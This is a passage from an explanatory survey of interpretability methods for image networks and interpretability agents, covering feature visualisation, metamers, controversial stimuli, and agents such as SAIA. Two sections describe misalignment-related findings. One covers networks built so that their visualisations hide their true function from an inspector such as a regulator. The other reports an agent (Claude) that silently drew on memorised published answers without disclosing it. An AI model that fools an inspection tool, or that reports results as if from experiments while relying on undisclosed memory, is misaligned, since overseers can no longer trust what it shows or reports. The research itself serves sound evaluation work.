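The strongest restriction is to require that the image come from a generative model. A generator *G* turns a list of numbers *z* into a realistic picture, and the software searches for the *z* that maximises *a*(*G*(*z*)). The results look the most like photographs, but it is unclear which of their features come from the network under study and which come from the generator. A generator trained only on portraits would produce a face for every unit, including one that responds to car wheels.

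A researcher could avoid these problems by collecting the photographs that excite a unit most. Photographs are natural images, but they also contain whatever usually appears alongside the cause of the unit's response. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that excite it most show whole dogs. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation isolates the cause, because the search adds only what raises the unit's activation. The experiments with people described below test this argument.

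### Dumbbells with arms

The method became widely known in June 2015 through *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They started from noise and computed images for classes such as "banana", requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated as they are in photographs. The pictures for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. The engineers suggested that the network might never have been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

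The arms in the dumbbell images are fairly good evidence of what the classifier learned. The only stated restriction concerned neighbouring pixels, which would not favour arms over any other smooth shape, so the arms most probably came from the classifier. With a modern image generator as the prior, the same picture would be much weaker evidence, because the generator might have learned to draw arms with dumbbells.

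The pictures show that arm-like shapes raised the score for "dumbbell", at least in those images. To find out whether the classifier would fail on a dumbbell lying on the floor, we would need the four-picture test from the wolf example, with the dumbbell and the arm each present or absent. If the dumbbell alone scores nearly as high as the dumbbell with an arm, the association does little harm.

The same post described a variant that starts from a photograph and has no particular target. The researcher picks a layer, and the software strengthens whatever that layer already responds to. In Olah and colleagues' version, the objective is the sum of the squared activations. The gradient of *a*² is 2*a* times the gradient of *a*, so a unit's influence on the picture grows with its activation. A cloud that slightly resembles a bird comes to look more like one, which raises the activation further,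 until a detailed bird appears. Low layers produced strokes and ornaments, and high layers produced whole objects. One network trained mostly on pictures of animals filled clouds with animals.

Google soon released the code as DeepDream, which grew into a small art movement, according to Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). DeepDream is hard to interpret as a probe because the starting photograph, the layer and the training data all shape the result, and the picture does not show which unit produced which part. In 2017 the researchers applied the technique to individual units instead.

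Researchers still draw broad conclusions from images optimised for a class. Zhu and Cangelosi computed such images for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. All four networks produced red-and-black spotted patterns for "ladybug", and the images from the small network MobileNet tended to repeat the insect several times. Zhu and Cangelosi think the images suggest that the class scores depend on global structure, not merely on local texture. But the repetition suggests the opposite, because a network that simply adds up local evidence, as the BagNets do, would also give a higher score to a picture full of ladybirds than to a picture of one.

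### Do the pictures help people predict a response?

If a picture shows what causes a unit to respond, a person who has studied the picture should be able to predict how the unit's response changes when part of a photograph is removed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, using channels from nine layers of Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

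For each channel, they took a photograph that excited it strongly and made two copies, each with a 90-pixel-wide square covering a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the channel more, so guessing would be right half the time. The instructions avoided technical terms and said that a machine "favoured" some images.

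Beside the two copies, most participants saw nine reference images for the channel. These were synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method, the photographs that excited the channel most, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. A control group saw none. The researchers recruited 50 people online for each condition, and the two first authors completed every condition as experts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

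| Reference images | Online participants | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 | 69 |
| Photographs | 67 | 73 |
| Mixture | 67 | 68 |
| Blurred photographs | 66 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 62 |

The margins of error for the online participants are 3 to 4 points, so the synthetic images did help, but only by about 7 points. Photographs helped just as much. Simple rules that ignore the channel also did well. Choosing the copy in which the main object stayed visible was right 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied area.

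The task may have been too imprecise to detect a real advantage. A large square often covers both an eye and the rest of the face, which synthetic images are supposed to help people tell apart. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size limits the test's precision. Some pairs of squares also differed little in their effect, and people did better when the difference was larger. Results varied widely between channels, from below chance for one to very good for a few, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black.

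But another task also supports the finding. In an earlier laboratory study, the same group asked people which of two different photographs would excite a unit more. Photographs were better references than synthetic images, and the group replicated that result online. The test photographs come from the same collection as the reference photographs, which may give photographs an advantage in both studies, though that advantage is fair if the aim is to predict how a network responds to photographs.

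### Networks built to produce false pictures

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), including three members of that group, later built networks in which a unit's picture is unrelated to its normal function.

Their first construction makes a unit respond to feathers in photographs while its computed image shows a doughnut. It uses an existing feather unit *F*, an existing doughnut unit *D* and a small added classifier *E* that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a computed image. This classifier has an easy job, because the search starts from noise and its pictures never look like photographs. With a large constant *k*, the wiring amounts to

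*B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*)

*C* = max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

*A* = *B* + *C*

Suppose *k* is 100. A photograph of feathers might give *F* = 12, *D* = 1 and *E* = 1. Then *B* is max(0, 1 − 100) = 0, *C* is 12 and the output *A* is 12, just as in the original network. During a search *E* is 0, so *C* is 0 and *A* equals *D*. The gradient therefore comes only from the doughnut unit, and the search produces an image of a doughnut.

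Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer of Inception-V1, so that every class had another class's picture. They could also make the pictures show the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier occasionally made errors.

A second construction, which needs no classifier, adds units with a threshold that no photograph reaches. Optimised images can reach it because they usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. The added units are inactive in normal use, but they activate during optimisation and determine the resulting image. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the optimised images for all 512 units almost identical without changing the network's accuracy.

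A company could in principle use such a trick to hide something from a regulator who inspects its model with these pictures. Geirhos and colleagues do not claim this is likely, and present the constructions mainly as proof that a picture can fail to reflect how the network normally behaves.

Their next experiment looked for a milder form of the same split in an ordinary Inception-V1. They computed an image for each class and compared the activations it caused, layer by layer, with those caused by photographs of the class. The measure was a rank correlation, *s*, rescaled as follows:

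similarity = (*s* for image and photographs − *s* for different classes) / (*s* for same class − *s* for different classes)

A value of 1 means that the computed cat resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. If the three correlations in some layer were 0.32, 0.30 and 0.50, the similarity would be 0.02/0.20, or 0.1. The similarity was close to zero through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

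Low similarity in the earliest layers is expected, because a generated picture of a cat has odd colours and lacks a realistic background. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such low-level differences are harmless. Similarity in the middle layers matters more, because units there supposedly respond to parts such as paws, which a good picture of a cat should contain. However, the check covers only class scores in one network. Researchers mostly use these pictures to study units in the middle of a network, and pictures made for those units might match photographs better or worse in the preceding layers.

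### What a maximum leaves open

The theoretical part of *Don't trust your eyes* examines how well a person could predict the activation for a new picture, given the results of a perfect search. Those results are the pictures with the highest and lowest activation, together with both values.

Guessing the midpoint between a unit's maximum and minimum activation is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other method can guarantee a smaller error for an unknown function, or even for a neural network trained in the usual way. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two pictures and the same two values for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range. In general, nobody can even be sure whether the activation for a new picture will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

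The result holds even for a linear unit with more than one pixel, although the best picture in the earlier example was the weight vector. That example fixed the picture's length, while the proof lets each pixel vary separately between 0 and 1. Under the proof's limits, the best pictures depend only on the signs of the weights, not their sizes. For example, a unit with weights of 6 and 1 and a unit with weights of 1 and 6 both reach their maximum of 7 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. Their pictures are therefore identical, but when only the first pixel is white, the first unit outputs 6 and the second outputs 1.

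The proof rules out guaranteed prediction, which is a strict standard. It considers functions that share a maximum but differ greatly elsewhere, and trained networks may rarely contain such pairs. If the researcher knows that a unit's response changes only slowly from one picture to the next, some prediction becomes possible. The 7 points that people gained in the 2021 experiment also show that the pictures carry some information in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them, and always together with other evidence such as photographs.

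One reply is to start from a natural photograph instead of noise. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) alters photographs to bring out whatever excites the unit. It reports that the altered photographs excite units through the same circuits as natural ones, while conventional visualisations do not. For class scores, the altered photographs followed the typical circuit more closely than unaltered ones did. Part of the match may be due to what remains of the original photograph, so a high similarity is easier to reach this way than from noise.

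### Drawing many samples instead of one maximum

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that looking for a single best picture is a mistake. Coin tosses illustrate why. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. Yet an actual sequence has about 600 heads, and nobody will ever observe 1,000. Pictures have even more dimensions than this sequence, and the highest-scoring picture can likewise be unlike any that occurs.

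They propose to describe a unit by a whole population of pictures:

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(*βs*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of a natural picture, *s*(*x*) is the activation and *β* sets how strongly activation counts. Of all populations with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural pictures, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions.

Suppose there are only three kinds of picture. Plain walls have probability 0.98 and activation 0, feathers have probability 0.02 and activation 3, and a strange noise pattern has probability 10⁻⁹ and activation 10. With *β* = 2, the weights are 0.98, 0.02 × *e*⁶ = 8.07 and 10⁻⁹ × *e*²⁰ = 0.49, so 85% of the samples show feathers and 5% show noise. With *β* = 3, 98% of the samples show noise. Pure maximisation always returns the noise. The method therefore still depends on choosing *β* sensibly.

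In practice, a diffusion model supplies *p*, and each step of removing noise also adjusts the image to increase the activation. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 features that a second network had extracted from the activations of DINOv3, an image model. They compared it with MACO, a form of activation maximisation from 2023, and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce images that excite the feature. All three methods reached similar activations. Four people and two AI models rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a common concept, without knowing which method had produced them. The people's average rating was 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, and both AI models also rated the new method highest.

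These ratings measure how clear the images look, which favours any method that relies on a good image generator. Participants did not have to predict a response, as they did in the 2021 experiment, so it remains unknown whether the clearer images are also more informative. The comparison also leaves out real photographs, which had matched synthetic images in that experiment. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the prior can favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural ones that matter to the model. For example, a method that avoids strange textures will not reveal that a unit responds to one.

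### The strongest picture and the clearest one

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) shows how far activation and recognisability can diverge. TRIBE v2 is a neural network that takes the activations of a video model and predicts the activity a brain scanner would measure at about 20,000 points on the human cortex. Bladon and Bent computed still images meant to excite one brain region at a time. They maximised the average predicted activity in the region minus the average everywhere else, because maximising the region's activity alone tended to excite many regions together. They used no generator, so that any face in the result would have to come from the models under study.

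Each of seven regions had five optimisation runs, each starting from different noise. The images for a region that responds to faces in real brains contained eyes, noses or jaws in all five runs. For a region that responds to motion, the images contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. The images for a region that responds to places contained only parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent do not interpret as scenes.

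The best image computed for the face region had a predicted activity of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing and −0.020 for random noise. The computed image's score was about four times the photograph's. That ratio is rough because it relies on a single photograph, but the computed image was expected to score higher because it was optimised to do so. It is an exaggerated stimulus and should not be interpreted as the model's representation of a typical face.

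Within the face region, the image with the most distinct eye, nose and mouth was not the one with the highest activity. Allowing colour raised the activity slightly, to 0.343, but covered the face with a fine pink and teal texture. That texture probably produced part of the extra activity. The grey version is easier to recognise because it has fewer ways to include the texture.

Bladon and Bent therefore recommend choosing representative images by eye from several runs. This makes the published pictures clearer, but it also lets the researcher's expectations influence the choice. Someone who knows that the region responds to faces will pick the most face-like result, and Bladon and Bent did replace one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face the procedure had ever produced. They suggest showing the images to human observers in future work. If those observers had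 to name what they saw in the images from every run, without knowing the target region, the researchers' expectations could no longer determine which pictures counted.

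## Test images designed to decide between rival explanations

An image computed to excite a unit often fits several explanations of what the unit detects. To decide between two explanations, a researcher needs an input for which they predict different responses. The wolf on grass and the dog on snow were such inputs, and they were easy to think of because the researcher already suspected that the classifier relied on snow. When the rival explanations are two whole networks, or when nobody has a suspicion yet, software can search for such images or generate them.

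### Images that two networks label differently

Suppose two networks both recognise handwritten digits, and a researcher wants to know which one does it more like the way people do. Ordinary test images are of little use, because if each network labels 99% of them correctly, the two can disagree on at most 2%, and on nearly all the rest both give the label people give.

A difference in accuracy wouldn't show which network is more like people. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, give the example of a network that separates pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, and professionals tend to photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could use traces that the camera leaves in the picture, which would make it very accurate but quite unlike people.

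Golan and colleagues instead computed images that two networks confidently label differently, which they call controversial stimuli. The two labels can't both be right, so however people label the image, their answer counts against at least one of the networks. The researcher doesn't need to know the correct label in advance.

To find an image that network A labels 7 and network B labels 3, the software maximises this score:

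*c*(*x*) = min{*p*A(7), 1 − *p*A(3), *p*B(3), 1 − *p*B(7)}

Here *p*A(7) is the probability, according to network A, that the image contains a 7. The group replaced softmax with a separate probability for each digit, because a person may see two digits in an image or none. Suppose A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.04 to 3, while B gives 0.90 to 3 and 0.10 to 7. The four terms are 0.95, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.90, and the score is the smallest of them, 0.90. If B also detects a 7, giving 0.97 to 7 and 0.02 to 3, the score drops to 0.02.

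The two terms with a minus sign exclude images that contain both digits. If both networks give 0.9 to 3 and 0.9 to 7, they agree completely, and the full score is only 0.1 because *p*A(7) and *p*B(3) are both high.

The search starts from random noise and, like activation maximisation, uses gradient ascent on the pixels, here to increase a smoothed version of the score. The group kept images that scored at least 0.75. The search can fail, for instance when both networks associate exactly the same images with each of the two digits.

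The first experiment compared nine networks trained on handwritten digits, which make 36 pairs. Thirty people rated 720 controversial images, 20 per pair, and 100 ordinary test digits. For each image, they gave the probability that each digit was present, on a five-point scale from 0 to 100%, and received no feedback. Each network's score is the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over the 30 people.

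Most of the networks were discriminative, meaning they had learned only to assign labels to images. A network called ABS, for "Analysis by Synthesis", is generative. It has a separate model of what images of each digit look like, and it picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. When the software paired two discriminative networks, one confidently detected a 7 in the images and the other a 3, but the images looked meaningless to people, which counts against both networks. When it paired a discriminative network with ABS, the result was almost always a recognisable digit, and it was the digit that ABS detected. ABS also had the highest correlation with the ratings.

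One possible reason for ABS's advantage was that it has a separate network for every digit. The group tried the same arrangement with ten discriminative networks, but this didn't make their responses more like people's. ABS also kept its advantage when the search started from real digits instead of noise.

In the second experiment, 60 people rated images for seven networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. JEM-20, which learns both to assign labels and to estimate how probable an image is, did best. One of the discriminative networks has the same architecture and did clearly worse, so the architecture can't explain the result. The difference in training might explain it, but JEM-20, unlike the other network, also adjusts its first-layer values 20 times before producing an output.

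These rankings depend on the mixture of images, and nearly 88% of the images in each experiment were controversial. On the ordinary digits alone, the discriminative networks predicted people's ratings better than ABS did. On the ordinary photographs alone, the best predictor was a discriminative network pretrained on ImageNet. On the controversial photographs alone, JEM-20 was not significantly better than adversarially trained networks, which are not generative. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

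Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may include something like a generative model. Their results are compatible with this, but adversarially trained networks also did well, which suggests that other ways of making a network less erratic on strange images bring its responses closer to people's.

The method also requires much more computation when there are many classes. Ten digits give 90 ordered pairs of labels for each pair of networks, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 999,000, so a researcher would have to use a sample of the label pairs.

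### Different pictures with the same activations

Controversial stimuli are used to compare the labels that networks give. A related method examines what information a network has discarded by a particular layer. It is named after metamers, which in colour vision are lights that look identical despite having different mixtures of wavelengths, because the eye has only three kinds of colour sensor.

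Networks also have metamers, which are different inputs that produce the same response. If a layer averages pairs of neighbouring pixels, the pairs (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5) both become 0.5. Every later layer then receives the same number, so the network must give the same answer. A person can still see that the first pair contains an edge and the second is plain grey.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, computed metamers for many networks and showed them to people. To make each metamer, they recorded the activations that a photograph caused at a chosen layer, then started from noise and changed the pixels until the activations at that layer matched. They kept an image only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations of two random pictures match each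 other, and only if the network gave it the photograph's label.

If a network discards only information that people don't need for recognition, people should recognise every metamer. If they can't recognise the dog in a metamer of a dog photograph, the network has discarded something they need to recognise it. Because the software can match any layer, researchers can also see roughly where in the network this happens.

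In the main test, 22 people saw metamers from five standard ImageNet networks and clicked on one of 16 category icons for each. A noise pattern followed each image. People recognized metamers from later layers less often, and for the last layers their accuracy was close to chance (about 6% with 16 options), while the networks classified the same images as accurately as they did photographs. Many metamers from late layers looked like noise. People's answers to these showed no reliable pattern, so the images apparently gave them not even a faint hint of the right category.

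Several changes to the networks or the search made little difference or only partly closed the gap:

- Five networks trained on larger collections gave the same result, and so did networks trained without labels. Labels are therefore not the cause.
- In two speech networks, metamers of spoken words from late layers sounded like noise.
- Training on restyled photographs, which raises shape bias, did not make the metamers more recognisable. The mismatch is therefore not just another effect of texture.
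- Adversarial training did make late metamers more recognisable, though still much less so than photographs. Random changes of the same size during training did not have this effect.
- A penalty on roughness during the search helped with an ordinary network, but less than adversarial training did.

Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a network resists adversarial changes and how recognisable its metamers are. Something about the training other than this resistance makes the metamers more recognisable.

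By its last layers, an ordinary classifier has discarded most of what distinguishes a photograph of a dog from certain patterns of noise. This doesn't show that the classifier uses noise-like patterns to recognise dogs in photographs, because the search for metamers, like activation maximisation, leads to images unlike any in the training data, and the network may behave oddly only on those images. Metamers are still better evidence than a single optimised image, because they have to match all of a layer's activations instead of raising one number.

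The invariances also seem to be peculiar to each network. Metamers that people failed to recognise tended to be unrecognisable to other networks too, and how well other networks recognised a network's metamers was a good predictor of how well people did. If recognising objects required a network to discard the information it does, other networks trained on the task should discard it as well and recognise the metamers.

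This procedure can't find images that people treat as the same, because nobody can compute gradients through a human brain. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) used participants' answers to search for such images instead. They started from a photograph and changed it in ways that altered chosen features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A participant saw the original and the altered version in turn, then saw one of them again and said which it was. The software adjusted the size of each change based on the answers until it found the smallest change people could detect.

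People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than to changes in its late ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the match between people and this network is worse in early processing. The 2023 test with icons found a mismatch in the late layers instead, but the two tests detect different kinds of mismatch. The icon test reveals information that people need and the network has discarded, and information discarded in one layer can't be recovered in later ones. The 2026 test reveals changes that affect the network's features but that people miss. It also covered only nine features, all of which summarize which patterns occur together regardless of position, so it provides little evidence about how people or the network process the layout of a picture.

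### Software that proposes and tests explanations

In the examples so far, the rivals were known at the start, either two networks or a network and people. A researcher who has only one network and doesn't know what it relies on must first come up with hypotheses. Since 2024, several groups have used agents to do this. Agents here are language models that can write programs, run them and use the results to decide what to do next.

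MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early example of an agent that uses images to test hypotheses about a unit. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a compact version of the instructions for such an agent. Under these instructions, the agent can retrieve the photographs that most excite a unit, generate pictures from text, edit pictures and measure the unit's activation for any of them. In each round, it writes a short program that tests one to three pictures or edits, then revises its hypotheses based on the results. It repeats this until it can give a description, and must conclude after 25 rounds.

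SAIA, a successor to MAIA, also checks its own conclusions. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built it on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It looks for attributes other than the object itself that raise or lower a classifier's score. For a network that detects teddy bears, one cycle went roughly as follows:

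1. The agent retrieves the photographs with the highest scores for "teddy bear" and lists attributes that they share.
2. It generates new pictures, or edits existing ones, so that an attribute is present in some and absent in others, and it measures the scores.
3. After several such experiments it reports a conclusion, in this case that the network prefers teddy bears in educational settings.
4. A separate copy of the language model reads the conclusion and writes ten descriptions of pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. All of them include a teddy bear.
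5. An image generator produces the 20 pictures and the network scores them. If the two averages are too close together, the agent receives the pictures and scores and starts again.

In the example, bears that a child was playing with scored highest, whether or not the setting was educational, so the next round tested interaction with a child. The agent can run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. Ten rounds cost about three dollars.

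To test whether the conclusions are right, Li and colleagues built 130 networks with known faults, each combining an existing object detector with a second network that checks for an attribute. For example, a bird detector gives its normal score when the bird is on a beach and a lower score when it is anywhere else. The 18 types of fault include colour, material, background and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Some faults go against stereotypes, as in a tie detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the tie.

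The main measure is the predictiveness score, which is the percentage of 20 generated pictures that match the predictions of the agent's description. According to the description, ten of the pictures should score high and ten should score low. If nine of the first ten and seven of the others score as predicted, the predictiveness score is 16/20, or 80%. Guessing gives 50%.

SAIA's predictiveness rose over the rounds and ended higher than three alternatives: a description based only on the highest-scoring photographs, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model, and the best of ten such agents. Some improvement is unsurprising, because SAIA revises its conclusion until it passes a test very similar to the one used for the final score. The best-of-ten comparison partly accounts for this, because it also selected its answer by predictiveness.

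SAIA had a smaller advantage on a second measure. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4 the true fault and two descriptions of it, and asked which description was closer. For networks with a strong fault, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over the alternatives in 59 to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

The advantage was clearest for networks with two faults. Five networks gave their full score only when both attributes were present, such as a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes in four of the five, and the MAIA-style agent in none. Five other networks gave their full score when either attribute was present, and SAIA identified both in only one of them. Either-or cases are hard because removing the beach doesn't change the score if the bench is wooden, just as covering one patch of snow had little effect on the wolf classifier while other snow remained. SAIA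 concluded that one such network gave higher scores to "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so SAIA had found a feature that occurs alongside the cause.

Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to networks in general use, including YOLOv8, a 2023 object detector that they tested in a version for self-driving cars. SAIA's conclusion was that the detection of pedestrians depends on the presence of a pedestrian crossing. The average score for "pedestrian" was 0.54 with a crossing and 0.33 without one on generated pictures, and 0.49 and 0.07 on real photographs.

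The photographs don't prove that the stripes are the cause, because people on a crossing may also be nearer the camera, or less hidden by parked cars, than people elsewhere in a street. Testing the same photograph with the stripes painted over would decide it. Other findings were weaker on real photographs. CLIP's score for "teacher" was 0.05 higher in classrooms than elsewhere in the generated images (0.22 against 0.17), but only 0.02 higher in the photographs (0.25 against 0.23).

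### Describing monkey neurons in words

The same approach works on models of a brain. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) described 438 neurons from V1, the first visual area of the monkey cortex, and 205 from V4, a later visual area. Earlier recordings had measured the neurons' responses to photographs. The study used digital twins, which are networks trained to predict each neuron's response to any image.

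The twins first ranked 1.2 million ImageNet photographs by each neuron's predicted response. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro had captioned the photographs in detail, and it then summarised the captions of the 15 photographs that excited the neuron most into a short description, such as a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight. For neurons that are active enough at rest, it also described the 15 photographs that suppressed the response most. An image generator made new pictures from the descriptions, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them. Unlike SAIA, the procedure never revises a description after the test.

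A feature's position, size and angle were hard to specify in words, so the software shifted, scaled and rotated each generated picture to find the version with the strongest effect. This search could raise the response to any picture, so the group also ran it on random photographs as a control. The table gives the percentage of neurons whose response to their best picture was in the extreme part of the range for natural photographs.

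| | Pictures from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, top 5% of responses | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4, top 1% of responses | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4, bottom 5% of responses | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V1, top 5% of responses | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1, bottom 5% of responses | 56.6 | 23.5 |

The descriptions of V1 neurons mostly concerned the angle and spacing of edges. Physiologists have known for decades that V1 neurons respond to these features, but the instructions did not mention this, so the match is a useful check that the method works. Descriptions of V4 neurons combined shape, colour and texture.

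The threshold is fairly lenient, because the top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, while each description came from the top 15. A picture can reach the top 5% and still excite the neuron much less than those 15 did, as Lad and colleagues acknowledge. Random photographs also make a fairly easy comparison, because generated pictures tend to show one clear object or pattern, which may excite many neurons. Pictures generated from another neuron's description would be a stricter control.

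A larger limitation is that no monkey saw the generated pictures. The results concern the twins, and the group kept only neurons that the twins predicted well (84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4). Lad and colleagues also point out that the captions, the generator and the V4 twin all come from models trained on similar photographs. All three may therefore reflect the same ImageNet features, whether or not the real neuron responds to them. The V4 twin uses an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and such networks have metamers that people recognise more easily. This could make the twin's neurons easier to describe in words than the monkey's.

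### When an editor changes more than it was asked to

Every experiment with generated pictures relies on the pictures differing in the intended way. Li and colleagues noticed that their generator produced a man almost every time the agent prompted it for "a person wearing a tie". A tie detector that depends on the wearer being a man would give those pictures high scores, and the results would not show that gender mattered.

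Li and colleagues tested this by replacing "a person" with "a man" in a share of the agent's requests, ranging from none to all, and with "a woman" in the rest. They report that SAIA found the dependence on men every time, but needed more rounds when the generator produced mostly men. In another test, they replaced half of the requests with blank ones, so that the resulting pictures were unrelated to the experiment. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these cases.

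Editing one picture should give a better control than generating two, because only the edited attribute is supposed to change, but editors often change other things too. Suppose an agent asks an editor to turn a navy suit red, and the score for "suit" falls from 0.85 to 0.55. The agent concludes that the network prefers dark suits, but the editor has also replaced the office behind the man with a plain wall. The scores below are invented, and the agent has measured only the top left and bottom right ones.

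| | Office | Plain wall |
|---|---|---|
| Navy suit | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Red suit | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The suit's colour changes the score by 0.02 and the background changes it by 0.28. The agent's conclusion is wrong, although its two measurements are correct. Another round of testing may not reveal the error, because the same editor is likely to make the same unwanted change again.

To remove unintended changes outside the suit, the researcher can copy the original pixels back everywhere else. Another control is a sham edit, in which the researcher gives the editor an instruction that should change nothing, such as making a navy suit navy. If the score moves anyway, editing alone affects the network. Someone who doesn't know the hypothesis can also help by listing every difference between the two pictures.

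SAIA's agent is instructed to ask the editor to replace an object rather than "remove" it, presumably because the editor handles removal badly. This causes a further problem. If the agent replaces a crossing with a puddle, a lower score could be due to the missing crossing or to the puddle.

### How an agent can get the right answer for the wrong reason

Even with perfect test inputs, somebody has to judge the agent's explanation. For real networks, unlike the 130 artificial ones, nobody knows the true answer. A common solution is to give the agent a problem that human researchers have already solved and compare the answers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) and then examined why the answers matched.

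Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studies language models instead of image networks. It tries to explain attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the current one. In one of the six tasks, a small language model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers had already published which heads help produce "Mary" and what each one does. The agent designs its own sentences, measures how the heads respond and writes an explanation for each head. GPT-5 then matches these explanations to the published ones.

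The agent did fairly well, but a simpler system did about as well, even though it received one fixed set of results and could not run experiments. The comparison is based only on final answers, so an agent that tests its hypotheses scores no higher than one that reaches the same answers without testing them.

A model can skip the work by remembering the published answer. When the group asked Claude what it knew about the "Mary and John" task, without giving it any data, it listed many of the heads by number and gave their functions. This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task while working on it, and most of its explanations used different terms from the published ones. Its answers also contained errors, which a reader might have taken as a sign of honest work. Claude showed no such memory of other tasks, but it could guess a plausible mechanism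 from the task alone.

To measure how much the answers depended on the data, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones:

result shown = (1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × scrambled result

An agent that relied only on memory would be equally accurate at any value of *α*. Accuracy fell sharply once *α* exceeded 0.7, so the agent did use the data. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because enough of the real pattern was still visible. The test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

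The published answer can also be wrong. Researchers had described one head in the language model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, which counted as an error by the agent. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

SAIA's artificial networks avoid both problems, because their faults are known and no earlier paper had described them. The agent could still guess the faults, since a language model can suggest without any experiment that a network associates teachers with classrooms or scientists with laboratories. SAIA did worse on faults that go against stereotypes, which suggests that its expectations influence its conclusions, though it improved over the rounds on those as well. A simple check would be to ask the agent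 for its best guess before it has any data and count only what the experiments add. Scrambling the classifier's scores, as Haklay and colleagues did with their results, would serve the same purpose.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the language model's output. The size of the change therefore serves as a distance between heads, and the researcher can check whether the agent has grouped together heads that are close. For each head, let *a* be the average distance to the others in its group and *b* the average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

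*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, *s* is 0.33. A negative value means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

Across five tasks, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the human researchers' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, which was better than random but mostly worse than the human groups. In four of the five tasks, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree more with the published ones.

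An agent can't pass this test by remembering a paper whose groups are wrong, because the distances come from the language model itself. But the test checks only which heads belong together, so an agent that groups them correctly gets the same score even if it describes every group wrongly.

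## Asking a model to draw

In the tests described so far, the model responded to a picture that the researcher supplied or computed with software. Researchers can also ask the model to draw one. To say how many wheels a bicycle has, a model needs only one fact, which its training text probably contains many times. To draw a bicycle, it also has to place the pedals, chain and handlebars, and the drawing can reveal mistakes about these that a one-word answer would not.

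A system may still draw an ordinary bicycle well just by imitating photographs. In September 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture*, looked for requests that imitation would not satisfy. He asked for the parts of ordinary things by their function, as in "Sketch a bicycle and label the parts that roll on the ground". The request never mentions wheels, so the system has to work out which parts it refers to. He argued that impossible scenes do not work well as tests because nobody can say what the correct picture would look like. When he asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for a person with the parts that hold things in purple, one of the ten pictures was a marginal success.

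### Three ways to produce a picture

What an error means depends on how the system makes its pictures.

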